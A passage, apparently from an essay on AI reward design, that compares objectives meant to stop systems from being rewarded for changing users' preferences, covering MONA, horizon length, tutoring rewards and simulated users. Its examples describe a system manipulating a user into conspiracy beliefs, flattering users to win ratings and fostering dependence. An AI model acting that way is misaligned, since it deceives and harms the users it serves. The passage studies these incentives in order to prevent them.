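| The person judges each step as it happens | Rewards converting Bob |
| The person at the end judges everything | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start judges everything | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
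| The person as they would have become without the system judges each step | Gives up on improvements the system could bring |
| The person judges each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Each action counts only its immediate reward | Allows quick manipulation and limits ability |
| One chosen set of preferences judges everything | Somebody has to choose it |
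| Every possible version of the person must find the system at least as good as doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

The fourth rule is the clearest attempt to exclude reward gained through changes in the user. Carroll and colleagues list *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) among the works with a similar objective. It scores each step by

$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{no system})\, R_{\theta}(a_t)$$

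Bob would not have become a conspiracy theorist without the system, so every conspiracy theory scores −100 and the system earns nothing by converting him. The causal diagram no longer has a path from the system's action through Bob's preferences to the reward.

The system may still change people as a side effect. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. He would keep longing for it if left alone, so this rule rewards a system for encouraging him to become a poet, even though that would make him unhappy. The rule also requires an estimate of how a person would have developed without the system. A randomised trial can provide that for a group on average, but not for an individual.

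### What a shorter horizon takes away

Rewarding a model over whole conversations can give it an incentive to ask clarifying questions, or to withhold an answer so that a student learns more. Shortening the horizon to prevent manipulation would also remove this incentive.

If the reward still comes from users' reactions, this may not make the model much safer. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying reply. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. They also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already was and too little to the quality of the latest reply. Training on such ratings could discourage useful questions and still reward flattery.

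MONA can preserve the questions if the overseer recognises their later value and approves of them. That may take more foresight than ordinary raters have, especially for trust, whose benefits may take weeks to appear. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from slower and more careful sources, including whole research projects. For rapport, that might mean approving the kinds of remark that have helped people in trials, instead of letting the model discover what keeps its own users attached.

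Objectives that exclude influence have a similar drawback, because teachers and therapists are supposed to change people. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Such a system needs an objective that rewards some changes and not others. Macina and colleagues designed a tutoring reward that comes close to this, because being liked can raise the tutor's score only if it helps the student learn.

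A longer horizon may therefore be less dangerous when someone can check the rewarded result without relying on the user's opinion. This is possible for mathematics and many kinds of software, but much harder for companionship, where the user's feelings are a large part of the result.

Simulated users involve the same trade-off. Training with a simulated user who never grows attached doesn't reward a model for making people dependent, but it also gives the model no practice in building trust. A simulator realistic enough to reward trust over many visits would probably reward dependence too, unless the training objective scored the two differently.
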